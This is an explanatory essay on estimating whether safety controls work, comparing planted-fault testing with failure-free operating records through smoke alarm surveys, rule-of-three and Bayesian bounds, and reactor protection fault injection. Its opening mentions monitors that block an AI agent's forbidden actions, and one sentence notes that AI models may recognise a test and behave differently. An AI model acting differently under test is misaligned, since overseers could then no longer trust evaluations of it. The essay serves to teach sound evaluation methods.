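# Fault injection and operating history as evidence that safety controls work

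## What a safety control is and why its failures are hard to see

A safety control is a device, program, person or procedure that exists to prevent, detect or limit a dangerous event. Examples include the relief valve on a boiler, the screener at an airport, the circuit that checks a computer's memory for errors, and the software monitor that reads an AI agent's actions and stops the forbidden ones. There are two main ways to get evidence that a control works. Engineers can introduce a fault on purpose and see whether the control responds, which is called fault injection. Or they can look at the control's operating history, which is the record of its real use, including any failures that somebody wrote down.

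A clean record is an operating history with no recorded incidents. Even a control that broke years ago can have one, because a lot has to happen before a failure is recorded. Clean records sound reassuring, but they accumulate without anyone doing anything.

### Controls that wait

Some controls act continuously, so ordinary use tests them. A refrigerator's thermostat switches the compressor on and off all day, and if it sticks, the milk goes sour and someone notices. Other controls act only on a demand, which is an occasion when the control is needed. An airbag may go the whole life of the car without one. The chance that such a control fails to act when needed is its probability of failure on demand, and ordinary use does not reveal it.

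A control can be busy all day and still, like an airbag, rarely face a demand, which is an event it exists to handle. An airport screener looks at thousands of bags, and a monitor may read every command that an AI agent issues, but a real weapon or a forbidden command may turn up once a year or never. Hours of operation are very little evidence that such a control works if almost none of them included a demand.

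A detector can fail in two ways. It can miss, which means the control fails to act on a demand (a false negative), or it can raise a false alarm, which means the control acts when there is no demand. Both are harmful. Participants at a 1995 workshop on fire detection at NIST, the American standards institute, observed that detectors for aircraft engines and cargo holds must not miss a fire, and that a false alarm there also carries a high penalty.

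False alarms are much easier to notice than misses. Everyone in the house hears a false alarm. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019), a review for the National Fire Protection Association, cites a 2010 poll of people whose smoke alarm had gone off at least once. Asked about the most recent time, 63% attributed it to normal cooking, smoking, steam and the like, and 5% said the alarm had alerted them to a real fire. (People could give more than one cause.) A miss makes no sound, and unless the fire does damage, people may have nothing to complain about.

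This matters because owners respond to the false alarms they hear by taking the battery out. The detector will then miss a real fire, and nobody will notice the failure until there is one. In an old press notice, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated that 16 million American homes had detectors that would not work in a fire, mainly because people forgot to replace run-down batteries or disconnected the device over false alarms. In Ahrens's figures for 2012–2016, 43% of the alarms that stayed silent in fires large enough to set them off had a missing or disconnected battery, and another 25% had a dead one.

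### What a silent smoke alarm tells its owner

A hallway alarm that has been silent for eight months could be working or dead, because either would stay silent in a house with no fire. The owner can infer from the silence that there was probably no fire, which they already knew, but can't tell whether the alarm works.

If the alarm is dead, that is a hidden failure, meaning a control has failed but nobody notices in normal operation because nothing needs the control to act. A flat spare tyre is another example. Designers try to make hidden failures noticeable, for instance with a low-battery chirp, but Ahrens notes that even people who care about fire safety may disable an alarm that starts chirping in the middle of the night.

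The owner learns more by pressing the test button. According to *How can I tell if my smoke alarm is working?*, a help page from the manufacturer Kidde, the button will sound the alarm if the electronic circuitry, the horn and the battery are working. The page does not list the sensor. According to the instructions for some other models, the button tests the sensor too, so which parts are tested depends on the model. If the button tests only the parts Kidde lists, an alarm with a failed sensing chamber could pass the test every month and still not sound in a fire.

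Real or artificial smoke tests an alarm's sensor, which the test button may not. For CPSC's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), inspectors went door to door across the United States between 2019 and 2024 and tested 1,314 alarms in 985 households. They first sprayed artificial smoke for three seconds from an aerosol can held one or two feet from the alarm, then waited ten seconds. If the alarm didn't sound, they wiped the grille with a cloth and sprayed again for longer. They pressed the button only if the alarm stayed silent after both sprays. If it then sounded, they labeled the sensor inoperable, since the horn and power evidently worked. If it didn't, they replaced the battery where possible and tested the alarm with smoke again.

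Of all the alarms, 79% worked at once, 13% worked after the inspector dealt with a missing or dead battery, and 9% did not work at all (percentages are rounded). Among households that believed all their alarms worked, 16% had at least one that failed the first test. Of the households that did not think all their alarms worked, 60% had at least one with a problem. A third of households with smoke alarms said they never tested them.

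Inspectors in this survey had canned smoke but no carbon monoxide, so they tested carbon monoxide alarms only by pressing the test button. CPSC nonetheless estimates that 49% of households have a "fully functional" carbon monoxide alarm. That estimate is based on a weaker test than the smoke alarm estimates, so it is probably best read as an upper limit.

### From a demand to a recorded incident

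Now go back to the clean record. For a failure of the hallway alarm to end up in anyone's files, five things have to happen in order:

1. A demand occurs: there is a fire that ought to set the alarm off.
2. The control misses.
3. Harm or some other visible effect follows.
4. Someone notices, and connects the effect with the silent alarm.
5. Someone records it.

Every recorded incident has passed through all five steps. The expected number of recorded incidents in a year is therefore a product:

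*Expected recorded incidents = demands per year × P(miss) × P(visible effect) × P(noticed) × P(recorded)*

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. P(noticed), for example, is the chance that someone notices given that a demand came, the control missed it and there was something to see. The owner cares about P(miss), but the record contains only the final count, and any of the five factors could explain a count of zero.

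A safety control's failure can be hard to see because the control is rarely needed. Ahrens gives an average of 355,400 reported home fires a year for the United States, which has roughly 125 million households, or one reported fire per household in about 350 years. Most smoke alarms will therefore never face a reported fire, and a dead one will look the same as a working one for its whole service life.

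It can come from P(miss), which is what people usually assume when they see a clean record.

It can come from the third factor, because something other than the control often detects the danger first. Ahrens quotes fire statistics from England for 2013–2018 on fires in which a smoke alarm operated but was not what raised the alarm. In about three in five of these fires, a person had already raised it. If those smoke alarms had not worked, the outcome would have been much the same, and there would have been no harm to trace back to them.

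The fourth factor, P(noticed), is lower for some controls than for others. A burnt kitchen is hard to overlook, but a thief who copies files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never learn that the lock failed. P(noticed) is lowest when the control is also the detector. A security screener's log, for example, lists the knives the screener found but not the ones that got through. If a detector is the only way to learn about a kind of event, P(noticed) after a miss is close to zero, and the log records fewer events as the detector gets worse.

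A 2004–05 CPSC survey, which Ahrens cites, found that people dealt with 97% of home fires without help from the fire department. Records based on fire department reports leave out nearly all of those fires.

The expected number of recorded incidents can be close to zero even when none of the factors is zero. Suppose a landlord owns 1,000 flats with an alarm in each, and 20 fires a year are big enough to trigger an alarm. In Ahrens's data, alarms failed to operate in 12% of reported fires that were large enough to trigger them, so take 12% as the miss probability. The remaining numbers are invented: a miss leads to visible harm one time in five, someone connects the harm with the alarm half the time, and a quarter of those cases get into the landlord's files. The expected count is 20 × 0.12 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.06 recorded incidents a year, which is about one every 17 years on average.

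If all 1,000 alarms in the building are dead, P(miss) goes to 1 and the expected count rises to 0.5 a year. Assuming incidents arrive independently, the landlord still has about a 60% chance of going a year without a recorded alarm failure.

A long enough clean record is some evidence that a control works, but estimating how much requires the number of demands (occasions when the control was needed), and often nobody has counted them. A single properly recorded incident proves that the control can miss, since all five steps must have occurred. If there are no recorded incidents, we can't tell which of those steps didn't occur.

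### What a planted fault adds

Fault injection controls every step in this chain except the miss itself. The tester creates the demand instead of waiting for one. Because the tester knows what the control should have done, a miss is obvious even if it harms nobody, and the tester is there to record it. The test therefore estimates P(miss), or at least the probability of missing the kind of thing the tester planted.

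A planted fault is a fault that someone introduces on purpose to see whether a control responds. For example, the test button on the safety switch for a bathroom socket makes a small current leak, and the switch should cut the power. If a control is meant to stop people or AI agents from doing something, the test is a planted violation, which is a forbidden act or object introduced on purpose. Examples include sending a sixteen-year-old into a shop to buy beer and putting a dummy weapon in a suitcase to test baggage screening.

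A test fixture is a known input that the control should always catch, kept so that the same test can be repeated. In a food factory, it may be a plastic wand with a small steel ball inside, which a worker sends through the metal detector at the start of each shift. Fixtures are good at showing that something has broken since the last test, but poor at showing how the control handles other inputs, such as a thin sliver of wire lying at an awkward angle.

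Coverage is the share of faults of a given kind that a control detects or handles, so a coverage figure means little without the kind of fault it refers to. If someone types 100 misspelled words into a document and the spelling checker flags 95, its coverage of misspellings is 95%, but its coverage of "there" where the writer meant "their" might be zero.

The drawback is that planted faults are artificial. Representativeness is how closely planted faults match real ones in kind, frequency and difficulty of detection. A fire drill announced a week ahead, for example, is not representative of a real fire. CPSC's spray has a similar weakness. From a foot or two away, the smoke always reaches the sensor, but in real fires it often doesn't. Ahrens reports that when alarms failed to operate in the 2004–05 survey, it was generally because smoke didn't reach them. She also describes experiments in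 which the researchers stopped testing with closed doors after the first few trials, because too little smoke escaped for alarms in hallways and adjacent rooms to detect.

Suppose 70% of real fires send smoke straight to the alarm, which misses 5% of them, and the other 30% start behind a closed door, where it misses 90%. The true probability of failure on demand is the average over the real mix of fires, 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 30%. A tester who only sprays from a foot away will measure 5%, and more sprays won't bring that estimate closer to 30%. In general, a planted test gives the right answer if the planted mix of faults matches the real mix, or if the control is equally likely to catch every kind of fault. The tester seldom knows that either condition holds.

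Unlike smoke alarms, people and AI models may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. And any test result applies only to the day of the test, since an owner can take the battery out of a smoke alarm that same evening.

For smoke alarms, the two kinds of evidence can be compared. CPSC's inspectors found at least one working alarm in 85% of the households where they tested. In Ahrens's fire department data, alarms operated in 88% of the reported fires that were large enough to set them off. The closeness of these figures may be partly coincidence, since the years differ and CPSC's figure includes carbon monoxide alarms. The fire data are also biased in both directions. Alarm systems that call the fire department automatically raise the rate by adding small fires in which the alarm worked. Unreported fires lower it, because a family that hears an ordinary alarm in time and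 puts the fire out may never report it. The operating history still gave a usable estimate because it contained many failures. It covered hundreds of thousands of fires a year, including about 25,700 in which an alarm should have sounded and did not. No single household, and hardly any landlord, has a record of that many fires and failures.

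## What a failure-free record can prove

Most people who judge a safety control have no failures to count. Dividing zero misses by the number of demands gives a miss probability of zero, which nobody should believe after a dozen demands. Evaluators usually ask instead how high the miss probability could be and still plausibly produce a record with no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a control has faced *n* demands and missed none. If it misses each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no misses in *n* demands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A control that misses 1% of demands has a 37% chance of handling 100 without a miss, so such a record doesn't rule out a 1% miss rate. A control that misses 10% would produce the same record less than once in 30,000 runs of 100 demands, so we can rule out a 10% miss rate.

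To find the dividing line, pick a chance small enough to call implausible, conventionally 5%, and solve for *p*:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* independent demands without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss probability is therefore about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. For a 99% bound, the 3 becomes 4.6.

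Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in 1983, in a paper called "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" Eypasch and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because keyhole surgery was booming and surgeons were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can only say that the risk is probably below 3%. Eypasch and colleagues give the formula for *n* above 30. At 30 it gives 10%, close to the exact 9.5%, but at 10 it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. Two demands without a failure rule out very little, because the exact bound is still 78%.

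The 95% means that if *p* were above 3/*n*, a failure-free record would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that *p* is below 3/*n*.

Also, *n* counts demands, not days. A household reports a fire about once in 350 years, so it would need around 10,000 years to collect the 30 fires needed to bound its alarm's miss probability at 10%. The rule also assumes that every miss is recorded. If only a fraction *q* of misses are, a clean record bounds *p* × *q*, and the bound on *p* rises to 3/(*nq*). The landlord with 1,000 flats, whose files recorded one miss in 40, would need 1,200 fires to bring the bound down to 10%, which would take 60 years at 20 fires a year.

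Some statisticians object to using the upper bound as if it were a cautious estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, an article on data with no failures, warns that this can backfire when someone uses the bound in a further calculation. Suppose a factory's old gas detector has caught ten leaks out of ten, so the bound on its miss probability is 26%. A manager who uses 26% in the case for replacing it will overstate the benefit, and may scrap a good detector for an untried one. The article recommends stating what one actually believes about the control, then using the record to update that belief.

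### Clean hours

Some systems, such as flight control computers, work continuously and could fail at any moment, so their record is measured in hours rather than separate demands. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much evidence a failure-free run of hours provides.

They assume that the system fails at a constant rate λ per hour. The time to the next failure then has an exponential distribution, so the chance of surviving *t* more hours is e^(−λ*t*) and the average time to failure is 1/λ. Because λ is unknown, they take a Bayesian approach. The observer describes their beliefs about λ before the test as a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with the test result to get the posterior.

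For the prior they use a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Roughly speaking, it describes someone who has already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. After *t₀* further hours without a failure, *a* stays the same and *b* becomes *b* + *t₀*. Averaging e^(−λ*t*) over the posterior gives the chance of surviving another *t* hours:

*R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ*

What about an observer who has no idea what λ is? The natural choice is to set both *a* and *b* to nearly zero, so that the data do all the work. Unfortunately this breaks down when there are no failures, because the posterior no longer adds up to 1 and can't predict anything. Littlewood and Strigini instead treat all values of λ as equally likely, which amounts to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0:

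*R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

If *t* equals *t₀*, this probability is one half, so a system that has run without failing has an even chance of running just as long again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 9% chance of another 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, since engineers nearly always know something about what they have built. So they also work backwards, asking what an observer must have believed beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. In two of their examples, the observer must have held almost all of that confidence before the test began. With *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837.2, the test raised the chance from 45.8% to 50%. With *a* = 0.5, it raised the chance from 49.9% to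 50%.

That confidence could in principle be justified, for example by the success of the same development method on earlier products. But if all *n* earlier products met the requirement, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 86% after five successes. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

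The same problem arises without Bayesian methods. Applied to hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/*t₀* on the failure rate, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the Bayesian and classical approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior beliefs are extremely strong.

### Very low failure rates

Some requirements are so far out of reach that a factor of ten matters little. The best-known, for civil airliners, is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Someone relying on observation alone would have to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds that the next billion will also be failure-free.

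Running many copies at once doesn't shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With one copy on test, the expected wait for the first failure is about 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies it is 114 years, and they say that test budgets for such systems rarely cover more than ten copies. Even then, a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

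Engineers use reliability growth models to estimate how reliable software has become after they fix the faults they find. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the expected time to discover the 23rd bug alone, at ten inputs a second, was 340,000 years. Across the experiment's six programs, the expected wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to be found first, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

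There is one escape, which Butler and Finelli mention and then set aside. If a system receives inputs only occasionally in real life, a tester can feed them in much faster. They calculated the expected test time for the same one-in-a-billion requirement, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second:

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
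| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli set slow systems aside because their subject was real-time software, and a flight control system cannot run on one input a month. But a standby control is a slow system, and its demands come so rarely that a tester may be able to fit several lifetimes of them into an afternoon. This is the main advantage of injecting faults. Butler and Finelli caution that slower systems usually take longer to process each input (a relief valve cannot be tested in a tenth of a second) and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

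Most safety controls also have much less strict requirements than one in a billion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that handles 4,602 test demands without a failure. This supports a claim, with 99% confidence, that its probability of failure on demand is below one in a thousand. The claim assumes that the tests have the same mix of demands as real use and that every failure in testing is detected.

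The computerised protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand of at most one in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the plant then found that one in 1,000 was sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could account for more of the claimed reliability. The regulators accepted the software based on how its makers had built and analysed it. Large-scale representative testing directly supported the figure only after the reactor was licensed.

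### Assuming the worst

The Bayesian method needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible value of the miss probability, and few experts can supply one. An expert might be willing to say only "I'm 99% sure it's below one in 2,000." Many priors fit that statement, and some lead to much more optimistic conclusions than others.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, deals with this by considering every prior consistent with what the expert said and using the one that gives the worst result. For the expert who is 99% sure that the miss probability is below 0.0005, the worst prior before any testing puts 99% of the weight at 0.0005 and the remaining 1% on a control that always fails. The chance of a miss on the next demand is then about 1.05%, nearly all of it from the 1% of doubt.

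A few clean demands greatly reduce the worst-case chance of a miss on the next demand. A control that always fails can't get through even one, so the worst case must now place the doubtful 1% at lower miss probabilities, where the control could have passed. After only 50 clean demands, the worst-case chance is down to 0.0573%. Further clean demands lower it very slowly, and never below 0.05%, because the expert didn't say how the 99% was spread out below 0.0005. It can go lower only if the expert commits to something more, such as a 10% chance that the system contains no faults.

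Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how many more failure-free demands an assessor needs when assuming less about the prior. Suppose the claim is that a piece of software will get through its next 46 demands with about 99% probability. If the assessor starts with a uniform prior, under which every miss probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. Now suppose the assessor commits only to the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges: below one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above that. Under the worst prior that fits, the assessor needs 46,861. That prior concentrates probability on miss rates low enough for the software to survive the test but high enough to undermine the claim. Across the claims and ranges that Salako and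 Muhammad tried, the failure-free record had to be roughly 39,000 to 52,000 demands long, around ten times as long as under the uniform prior.

Failures in the record increase the number of demands needed to support the same claim. With one failure, it takes 9,229 demands under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the worst prior. With five failures, it takes 27,734 and 147,800. In some cases, no amount of later success can make up for a single failure. For example, if the middle range extended up to a miss probability of 0.0003 instead of 0.0001, the worst prior would put the software at 0.0003, where its chance of surviving 46 demands is below the required 99%. Further demands without failure would never change that worst-case estimate.

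After a failure has led to a fix, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed this in earlier work that Salako and Muhammad cite.

### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

All of these calculations assume that demands are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. This assumption is often false. A self-driving car that enters fog may make several mistakes in a row, and a program that has corrupted its own memory is likely to fail again. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the worst-case method to cases where the assessor isn't sure that demands are independent.

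The two unknowns in their model are the overall probability of failure, *x*, and the probability that one failure is followed by another, λ (here no longer a rate per hour). If the two are equal, the runs are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts. If λ is 1, every run in the test has the same outcome, so a thousand failure-free runs provide no more information than one.

In one example, the assessor begins 75% confident that the miss probability is at most one in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below one in 10,000. If the assessor has any suspicion that the runs are positively correlated, confidence rises at first as clean runs accumulate, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero.

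A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three possibilities:

- The control misses one demand in 100,000 (prior probability 75%).
- The control misses one demand in 1,000 (24%).
- The control is bad, but the program that checks the results is broken and always reports success (1%).

The second possibility was a control that misses about one demand in 1,000. After 10,000 clean demands this is very unlikely, because such a control would have missed about ten times by then, and the probability that the control is good has risen from 75% to 98.5%. But after a million clean demands, even the good control should have missed about ten times. A clean record that long is very unlikely unless the checker is broken, so the probability that the control is good drops to 0.3%.

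Suppose that the record of a million demands contains one failure. A checker that always reports success couldn't have recorded it, which rules out the third possibility and leaves the good control as the only plausible explanation. This is why Salako and Zhao find that a record with a few failures can support more confidence than one with none. The failures show that the tests can produce a failure and that someone would notice it. But each failure also means that the assessor needs many more successes afterwards.

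The bound on the failure probability depends heavily on how much the assessor suspects that the tests are correlated. In another example, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% bound is 0.000047. Allowing a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated raises it about 2,000-fold, to 0.1.

Confidence falls only once the record is cleaner than the best control the assessor considers possible could plausibly have produced. In the simplified version, moving one percentage point of the prior from the good control to a nearly perfect one, which misses once in a billion demands, would leave confidence at about 50% after a million clean demands instead of 0.3%. Salako and Zhao make a similar exception for systems simple enough to have no faults at all, such as some reactor protection systems. For these, clean running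 never lowers confidence, but it may not raise it to certainty either. If the assessor starts out 70% sure that there are no faults and gives correlation a 5% chance, their formula gives a confidence that levels off at about 93%, because more tests of the same kind can't show whether the system is perfect or the tests were too easy.

Few standby controls will ever have a failure-free record long enough for confidence in them to start falling. But a clean record of any length can mislead because the tests were easy or the checker overlooked failures, the two explanations Salako and Zhao offer.

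### A clean year against twenty planted faults

The same reasoning can be used to compare a clean record directly with a planted test. The numbers here are invented, and the arithmetic is the author's own.

Suppose a control is either good and misses 1% of demands, or bad and misses 50%. Demands occur twice a year on average, and people notice half of all misses. The strength of a piece of evidence for "good" is its probability if the control is good divided by its probability if the control is bad.

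A good control produces 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.01 noticed misses a year on average, and a bad one produces 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If demands arrive at random, the chance of a year with no noticed miss is e^(−0.01), or 99%, for the good control and e^(−0.5), or 61%, for the bad one. Such a year is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with a good control as with a bad one. Someone who was 50% confident that the control was good should become 62% confident after seeing it. With exactly two demands every year, the ratio would be about 1.8.

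A noticed miss is much stronger evidence than a clean year. One miss in the first year would favour the hypothesis that the control is bad by about 31 to 1, and it would take seven clean years to cancel that out.

Suppose that a tester plants twenty faults and the control catches them all. A good control does this with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and a bad one with probability 0.5²⁰, slightly less than one in a million. The result is therefore about 860,000 times more likely with a good control than with a bad one. This is as much evidence as 28 clean years would provide, and the tester may have needed only a morning to collect it.

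That figure holds only if planted faults are as hard to catch as real ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the planted faults are so easy that even a bad control would catch all twenty. The probability of a perfect score from a bad control is then just over 10%, and the ratio drops from 860,000 to about 8 to 1. That is about as much evidence as four years without a failure, which is still a lot for a morning's work. But the ratio now depends far more on the doubt about how easy the faults are than on how many there are.

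Planting more faults of the same kind won't help. With these numbers, the ratio peaks at about 9 to 1 after nine faults, then slowly falls to less than 4 to 1 after a hundred. Even a good control would probably have missed one of a hundred real faults, so a perfect score starts to look like a sign that the test was easy, as it did in Salako and Zhao's examples.

If the control catches nineteen of the twenty faults, the ratio rises to nearly 10,000 to 1, because the miss rules out a test that any control would pass. The miss strengthens the evidence this much only if even a bad control would catch every easy fault. If a bad control would catch 95% of them, nineteen out of twenty favours "good" by only about 4 to 1, and twenty out of twenty is again the better result, at about 23 to 1.

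A clean operating record has a similar limit. If there is a 10% chance that nobody would ever hear about a bad control's misses, the record can favour "good" over "bad" by at most 10 to 1, however many clean years it covers. Raising either limit requires reducing the 10% chance behind it. For the operating record, this means checking whether known failures reached the files. For the planted test, it means comparing planted faults with real ones, or planting harder faults until a control already known to be bad starts to miss them.

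## Fault injection experiments on hardware and software

Radiation sometimes flips a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Programmers can guard against this, for example by storing important data twice along with a checksum, but they need to test whether the guard works. In *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) explain that waiting for flips to happen naturally would take too long. Using error rates from large field studies of memory chips, they calculated that a program that runs for one second and uses one megabyte has about a 1.3 in ten trillion chance of suffering a flip. At that rate, the program would have to run non-stop for about 240,000 years, on average, before its first flip, and many flips do no harm.

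Engineers therefore flip the bits themselves. They call a series of these experiments a campaign. A campaign may include thousands of faults because a computer can run most of it unattended.

### The steps of a campaign

Suppose a tester wants to know how well duplicate copies and checksums protect a program. The campaign would go roughly like this:

1. Choose a fault model, which is a description of the kind of fault to inject. Here it is a single memory bit that flips once. Other models include a bit stuck at 0 and a garbled message between two processors.
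2. Choose a location and a time, usually at random. This might be the third bit at some memory address, two million clock cycles after the program starts.
3. Run the program without a fault and record its output. Engineers call this reference run the golden run.
4. Reset the computer, start the program again with the same inputs, pause it at the chosen cycle, flip the bit and let the program continue.
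5. Compare the output with the golden run, check the error log and classify the outcome.
6. Pick another location and time, and repeat.

There are four main outcomes:

- No effect: the output is correct and there is no alarm, perhaps because the program overwrote the flipped bit before reading it.
- Detected: the control raises an alarm, but the program stops or gives a wrong answer.
- Handled: the control catches the error and the program still gives the right answer.
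- Missed: the answer is wrong or never comes, and there is no alarm.

A correct output without an alarm is the hardest outcome to interpret. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) point out in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* that the error may still be hidden in the system, or another mechanism that the tester wasn't monitoring may have removed it. The result also depends on how long the tester watches. If the control takes twelve seconds to detect an error and the tester stops after ten, the record will show no detection.

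The simplest estimate of coverage is the number of faults that the control caught divided by the number injected, *n*. ("Caught" can mean detected or handled, depending on what the control is supposed to do.) If the tester counts every fault without a recorded detection as a failure of the control, a limited observation time can only make this estimate too low, as Arlat and colleagues note. When there are enough misses, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the coverage *C* is:

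*C ± 1.96 × √(C(1 − C)/n)*

If the control catches 990 of 1,000 injected faults, its estimated detection probability is 99%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.4% to 99.6%. This interval is narrow, but it still allows a miss probability anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%, a fourfold range. If the control catches every fault, the normal-approximation formula gives an interval of zero width. The rule of three is then a better guide, with a lower bound of about 1 − 3/*n* for *n* injected faults.

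These intervals account only for chance variation in which faults were sampled. To avoid bias, Arlat and colleagues recommend randomly sampling both the faults and the workload from those the system would meet in real operation. A tester who only wants to find bugs in the error-handling code can ignore this advice, because a fault that would never occur naturally can still expose a bug, though it provides little evidence about coverage.

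### Ways of getting a fault into a machine

Early experimenters exposed chips to a radiation source, such as californium-252. This produces realistic faults, including some in parts of the chip that no program can read. However, the tester can't choose which bit is hit or when, and so can't repeat an interesting fault. Schirmeier and colleagues add that such experiments are extremely expensive and that radioactive material is awkward to handle. Electromagnetic interference, another physical method, is also hard to aim.

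A tester can instead force false signals onto a chip's pins, the metal contacts that connect it to the circuit board. This imitates bad connections and corrupted traffic between chips well, but it reaches the inside of a chip only indirectly. Rimén and colleagues found in 1994 that pin-level injection could reproduce only a small share of the bit flips that occur inside a processor. Even if a control handles every injected pin fault, that may be weak evidence that it can handle internal faults.

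Simulation gives the tester the most control. The tester can change any bit in the model at any clock cycle and repeat the experiment exactly. But a detailed model runs far more slowly than the real chip, and the tester can't inject faults into anything the model leaves out.

Finally, a program or a debugger can change values on the real hardware. This is cheap and precise, and the system otherwise runs normally. The method can change only what the software or debugger can access, mainly memory and the processor's registers (the small stores that hold the values it is working on). It may also disturb the system in ways a real fault would not, for instance by pausing the processor.

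### Why a fraction of a percent matters

Take a system with two identical units, either of which can do the whole job. Each fails at a rate of 0.0001 an hour, or about once in 14 months. If the system notices that a unit has failed, it switches to the other one. If it doesn't notice, the whole system fails. With coverage *C*, the rate of unhandled faults is:

*2 × 0.0001 × (1 − C) per hour*

At 99% coverage, an unhandled fault occurs once every 57 years on average, and at 99.9%, once every 570 years. To get the same tenfold improvement from better hardware, the owner would need units that fail a tenth as often.

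The system also fails if the second unit breaks before anyone has repaired the first. If repairs take ten hours, this happens about 2 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 × 10 times an hour, or once in 570 years. So at 99% coverage, unhandled faults cause ten times as many system failures as running out of units does. Arlat and colleagues say that poor coverage is usually the much larger risk in systems with spare units, especially on short missions. Below 50% coverage, adding the second unit makes the system more likely to fail, because there are twice as many units to fail and the system fails to handle more than half of the failures.

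### Two reactor protection systems

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to know whether fault injection could help it assess the digital instrumentation and control (I&C) systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Engineers at the University of Virginia tried it on two commercial systems, each a scaled-down reactor protection system that reads sensors and orders a shutdown, or trip, if something like the coolant flow goes wrong. They reported the results in NRC's *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012). NRC cautions that the results illustrate what fault injection can measure and are not an assessment of the two products.

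For most experiments, the engineers first reset the system so that its start-up tests could clear the effects of the previous fault. A test computer then fed it sensor readings from a plant simulator. The computer started a simulated loss-of-coolant accident, injected a fault into a processor, and recorded outputs and error messages for 12 seconds on the first system and 30 seconds on the second. A campaign of 200 faults on the second system took about 17 hours, including resets and downloads.

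On the first system, the engineers injected 5,743 faults into processor registers and about 7,500 into memory, at roughly 500 locations. They found no fault that took effect without being detected. They also garbled messages on the network between the processors 1,600 times, for up to a tenth of a second at a time. Short disturbances often produced no error report, probably because the system successfully resent the message. The system reported nearly all the longer ones, but it did not report two that lasted 60 and 75 milliseconds, both longer than its 50-millisecond control cycle.

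When the engineers tried to time faults precisely, the injection equipment often paused the processor for so long that a watchdog timer, which checks that the processor is still running, tripped and ruined the experiment. They built a faster injector for the second system and found no uncovered faults in more than 10,000 injections.

In the largest group of experiments on the second system, testers injected 8,883 faults into the protection software and the operating system. The system detected and handled 8,218 of them, and the other 665 produced no response. In 29 cases, the processor would not restart until someone removed and reinserted its circuit board. The engineers traced most of these cases to a diagnostic that counts faults and blocks a restart after too many. Blocking a restart may be sensible when a board is failing, but the testers had injected these faults into a working board.

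NRC left the 665 no-response faults out of its coverage estimates. Of the faults it counted in the protection software, the system detected all 6,159, which gives a lower bound of 99.95% on coverage. Another 346 faults in that software produced no response. If the system should have detected all of them but missed them, coverage would be only 94.7%. Uncertainty about these faults could therefore affect the estimate about a hundred times as much as the statistical uncertainty.

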